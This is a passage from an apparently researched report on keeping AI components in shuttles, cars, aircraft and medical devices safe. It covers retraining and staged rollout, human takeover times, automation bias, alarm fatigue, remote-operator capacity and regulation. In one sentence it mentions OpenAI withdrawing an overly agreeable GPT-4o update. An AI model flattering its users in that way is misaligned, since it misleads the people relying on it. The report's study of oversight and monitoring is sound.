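If the cause was drift, the engineers will probably want to retrain the model. They can compare the new version with the old one by replaying the same recordings through both. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians. Both versions miss 150 of them, the old one alone misses another 250, and the new one alone misses another 100. The miss rate falls from 4 to 2.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

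The update has nevertheless introduced 100 new misses, and the engineers should examine each of them. If most involve wheelchair users, the update has a serious defect despite the better average. Replayed recordings also cannot show how people would have reacted to a shuttle that drove differently, so the engineers still need tests with the whole vehicle.

A gradual release limits the harm from problems that these tests miss. Suppose an update causes one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. If the operator installs it on 5 of the 100 shuttles, those 5 will drive a total of 700 hours in two weeks and have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Installing it on the whole fleet would almost certainly reveal the problem, but would cause about 14 failures in the same period.

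Engineers can restore the old model quickly because it has already passed its tests. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update within four days. Engineers also have to restore the model's matching input processing, thresholds and monitor, since an old model can fail with new surrounding software. Restoring the old model helps only if the update caused the problem. If the world has changed, the old model may be worse than the new one, and the machine needs to be restricted until a better model is ready.

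Regulators can approve some updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on doing so for AI in medical devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the maker will implement and test them, and what risks they create. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the maker can then internally document minor changes covered by the plan, but other changes need a focused review or a new submission.

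For example, a plan could let a company retrain its pneumonia model on scans from new hospitals, provided the model still detects at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed test. Such a plan makes it easier to repair drift quickly, but a fixed test set can go out of date, so the plan should also require testing on recent cases.

### How well people take over

Many designs hand control to a person when the AI component fails. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) used a driving simulator to measure how long 26 people took to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

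UN Regulation 157 gives drivers 10 seconds before an automated lane-keeping car begins to stop by itself. A typical driver in the experiment would have taken over well within that time, but the slowest would not have. The drivers were under no time pressure, so their times probably overstate the delay in an emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them involving urgent situations, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they held a phone or another device. They were faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, but drivers on the road rarely have such recent practice.

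A driver who touches the steering wheel has also only started to take over. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Handing control to the driver is therefore reasonable when the car can predict a motorway exit a minute ahead, but it is a poor response to a sudden failure of perception.

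People may also fail to intervene because the system has worked well so far. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane, and 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told all the drivers about the system's limits and reminded inattentive ones to watch the road. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have prevented these crashes, because the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

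Experts can rely too much on AI as well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The study included many errors, so it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic, but it shows that a radiologist who checks every scan is not a fully independent safeguard.

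Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of this tendency. The test-track results suggest that awareness alone achieves little. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist objects that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, likewise states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

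Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people start to ignore the monitor. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 89 per cent were false.

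Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) analysed 210 hours of video from a children's hospital to study how alarms affect nurses' response times. On an ordinary ward, 99 per cent of the alarms about patients' conditions required no action. The more of these no-action alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. Busy periods could explain part of this pattern, since they produce more alarms and leave nurses less time to respond.

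The process industry's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, treats about 12 alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage. In the earlier example, each shuttle raised 3.6 false alarms an hour, so an operator responsible for 20 shuttles would receive 72, six times the limit. The shuttles should therefore handle brief alarms themselves and call the operator only when they need a decision.

### One operator and many machines

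One remote operator can supervise several vehicles because each vehicle rarely needs help. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars received assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 60 per cent of a shift.

Requests arrive irregularly, so a car may have to wait even if its assistant has plenty of spare time overall. If requests are independent and each assistant serves a fixed group of 20 cars, the assistant will be busy when about 60 per cent of new requests arrive. If 10 assistants instead share 200 cars, all 10 are rarely busy at once, and the chance of waiting is about 10 per cent, according to standard queueing theory.

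Sharing assistants among cars does not help if the requests have a common cause. Ten assistants can serve at most 10 of the 200 cars at a time, so the queue keeps growing once the cars need help more than 5 per cent of the time. An increase from 3 to 6 per cent is enough to cause this, and the San Francisco power cut probably caused a much larger increase. Average waiting times on ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to waits during such an event. An operator can test its capacity by simulating simultaneous requests from a whole district, and can rank requests so that a car on a railway crossing gets help before one in a parking bay.

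A remote assistant who answers quickly still has to understand the scene. Unlike a driver in the car, the assistant may be seeing the street for the first time, through cameras that are contributing to the fault. The car should therefore already be in a state it can maintain safely when it requests help.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires resilience to faults and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after sale, under a written plan.

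*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 15 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, but it will have little practical effect before those dates because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also delayed.

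These articles do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The 2026 amendment treats machinery the same way. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Of the machines discussed so far, clinical devices are therefore the main ones the three articles will cover directly.

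Under the amendment, a company that sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining a model could count as a significant change, so some companies may have a reason to leave an outdated model in service.

In aviation, EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which covers operations where the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12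 August. A voluntary aviation standard, ASTM F3269, describes the runtime assurance architecture, with a monitor, a switch and recovery functions.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the approval of two sets of UN rules in June 2026. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model for national rules. UN Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. Under a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the participating countries have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will fail. Otherwise, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

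Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers also need a safety management system. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate because, as Koopman pointed out, the remaining risk need not be minimal. In October 2026, officials and manufacturers held a first workshop on applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

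In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document recommends that industrial plants using AI have human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms that keep critical operations running when the AI fails.

The table compares these documents with the general and automotive standards introduced earlier:

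| Document | Status in December 2026 | Requires a monitor? | Names a safe state? | Numerical limit for drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to monitor the system | Yes, but does not define it | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; same dates | No | Fail-safe plans are optional | No, but providers must declare accuracy |
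| AI Act, Article 72 | Law; in practice, same dates | Yes, after sale | No | No |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Performance monitoring | Override and recovery | No |
| EASA, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Performance monitoring | Override and recovery | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; advice only | Describes monitors | Yes, as a general concept | No |
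| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft; Part 3 at committee stage in April 2026 | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published December 2024; voluntary | Measures during operation | Through the vehicle's safety design | No |
| ASTM F3269 (aircraft) | 2021 edition; voluntary | Yes, on board | Recovery function | No |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting objections until January 2027 | Yes, after deployment | Mitigated risk condition | No |
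| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final; not binding | As part of the maker's plan | No | The maker's own criteria |
| FDA work on real-world performance | Request for comment; closed December 2025 | No | No | No |
| Multi-agency principles for plants | Published December 2025; not binding | Recommended | Fail-safe mechanisms | No |

Most of the monitoring in these documents is slow and done by a company. ASTM F3269 is the clearest exception, because a design must have an onboard monitor to meet it. None of the finished documents sets a general limit for drift.

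Article 14's wording also assumes that halting is safe. This is true of a shuttle in a parking bay but not of an insulin pump that a patient depends on. The phrase "or a similar procedure" gives designers some flexibility, which they should use to specify the safe state for each situation.

### The dispute over fixed limits

Regulators have reason to avoid a single numerical limit on drift, because a rise in missed cases from 2 to 4 per cent could be tolerable in a model that sorts routine scans and unacceptable in one that controls brakes. EASA argues that assurance effort should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes matching the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of each risk.

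The EU used the same reasoning when it dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The amending regulation states that the change gives providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The FDA has not settled on a limit either. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked companies and hospitals how they define a decline in performance and what triggers a closer evaluation. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, although Fenwick's summary calls it draft guidance. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that new frameworks for real-world performance are among the agency's priorities for 2026 but have not yet appeared.

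A rule that sets a fixed limit would also have to specify how many cases to test. Suppose a regulator orders hospitals to withdraw any model that recognises fewer than 90 per cent of pneumonia cases, and a clinic tests its model on 50 confirmed cases. A model that truly recognises 92 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of failing the test, while one that has deteriorated to 85 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of passing. Small clinics might need to pool their data to have enough cases.

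The argument for firm limits is that flexible wording does not require anyone to act at a particular point. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that it meets. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital left its alert for deteriorating patients unchanged even though the alert's performance had clearly declined. None of the finished documents in the table specifies when a hospital would have to switch off such a system.

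The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding of it. The association also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace their decisions. This requirement would exclude many neural networks, including some that runtime assurance could make acceptably safe, so the demand for equal control is more convincing than the demand for complete traceability.

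Lawmakers can set firm numbers when they want certainty. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, insisted on fixed dates instead. UN Regulation 157 also sets the number of seconds drivers have to take over. Unlike an error rate, however, a date or a number of seconds means the same thing for every system.

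A workable compromise is to require each provider to declare its own limit before release. Article 15 of the AI Act comes close to this. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and to make it perform consistently throughout its life, so a clear fall below the declared level could count as a violation and trigger the duty to correct it. But the Article does not specify how large a fall matters, how many cases the provider must check or how quickly it must respond.

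The shuttle's operator could fill these gaps by promising to review 1,000 pedestrians every three months and to restrict the fleet within 24 hours if the detector missed more than 3 per cent of them. About 1 per cent of reviews would lead to a needless restriction if the detector still missed 2 per cent of pedestrians, and about 94 per cent would lead to a restriction if its miss rate had risen to 4 per cent. The operator would need a separate sample for fog, because 1,000 ordinary cases might include only a few in fog. A regulator could then check whether the operator had kept its promise without setting one error rate for every machine.
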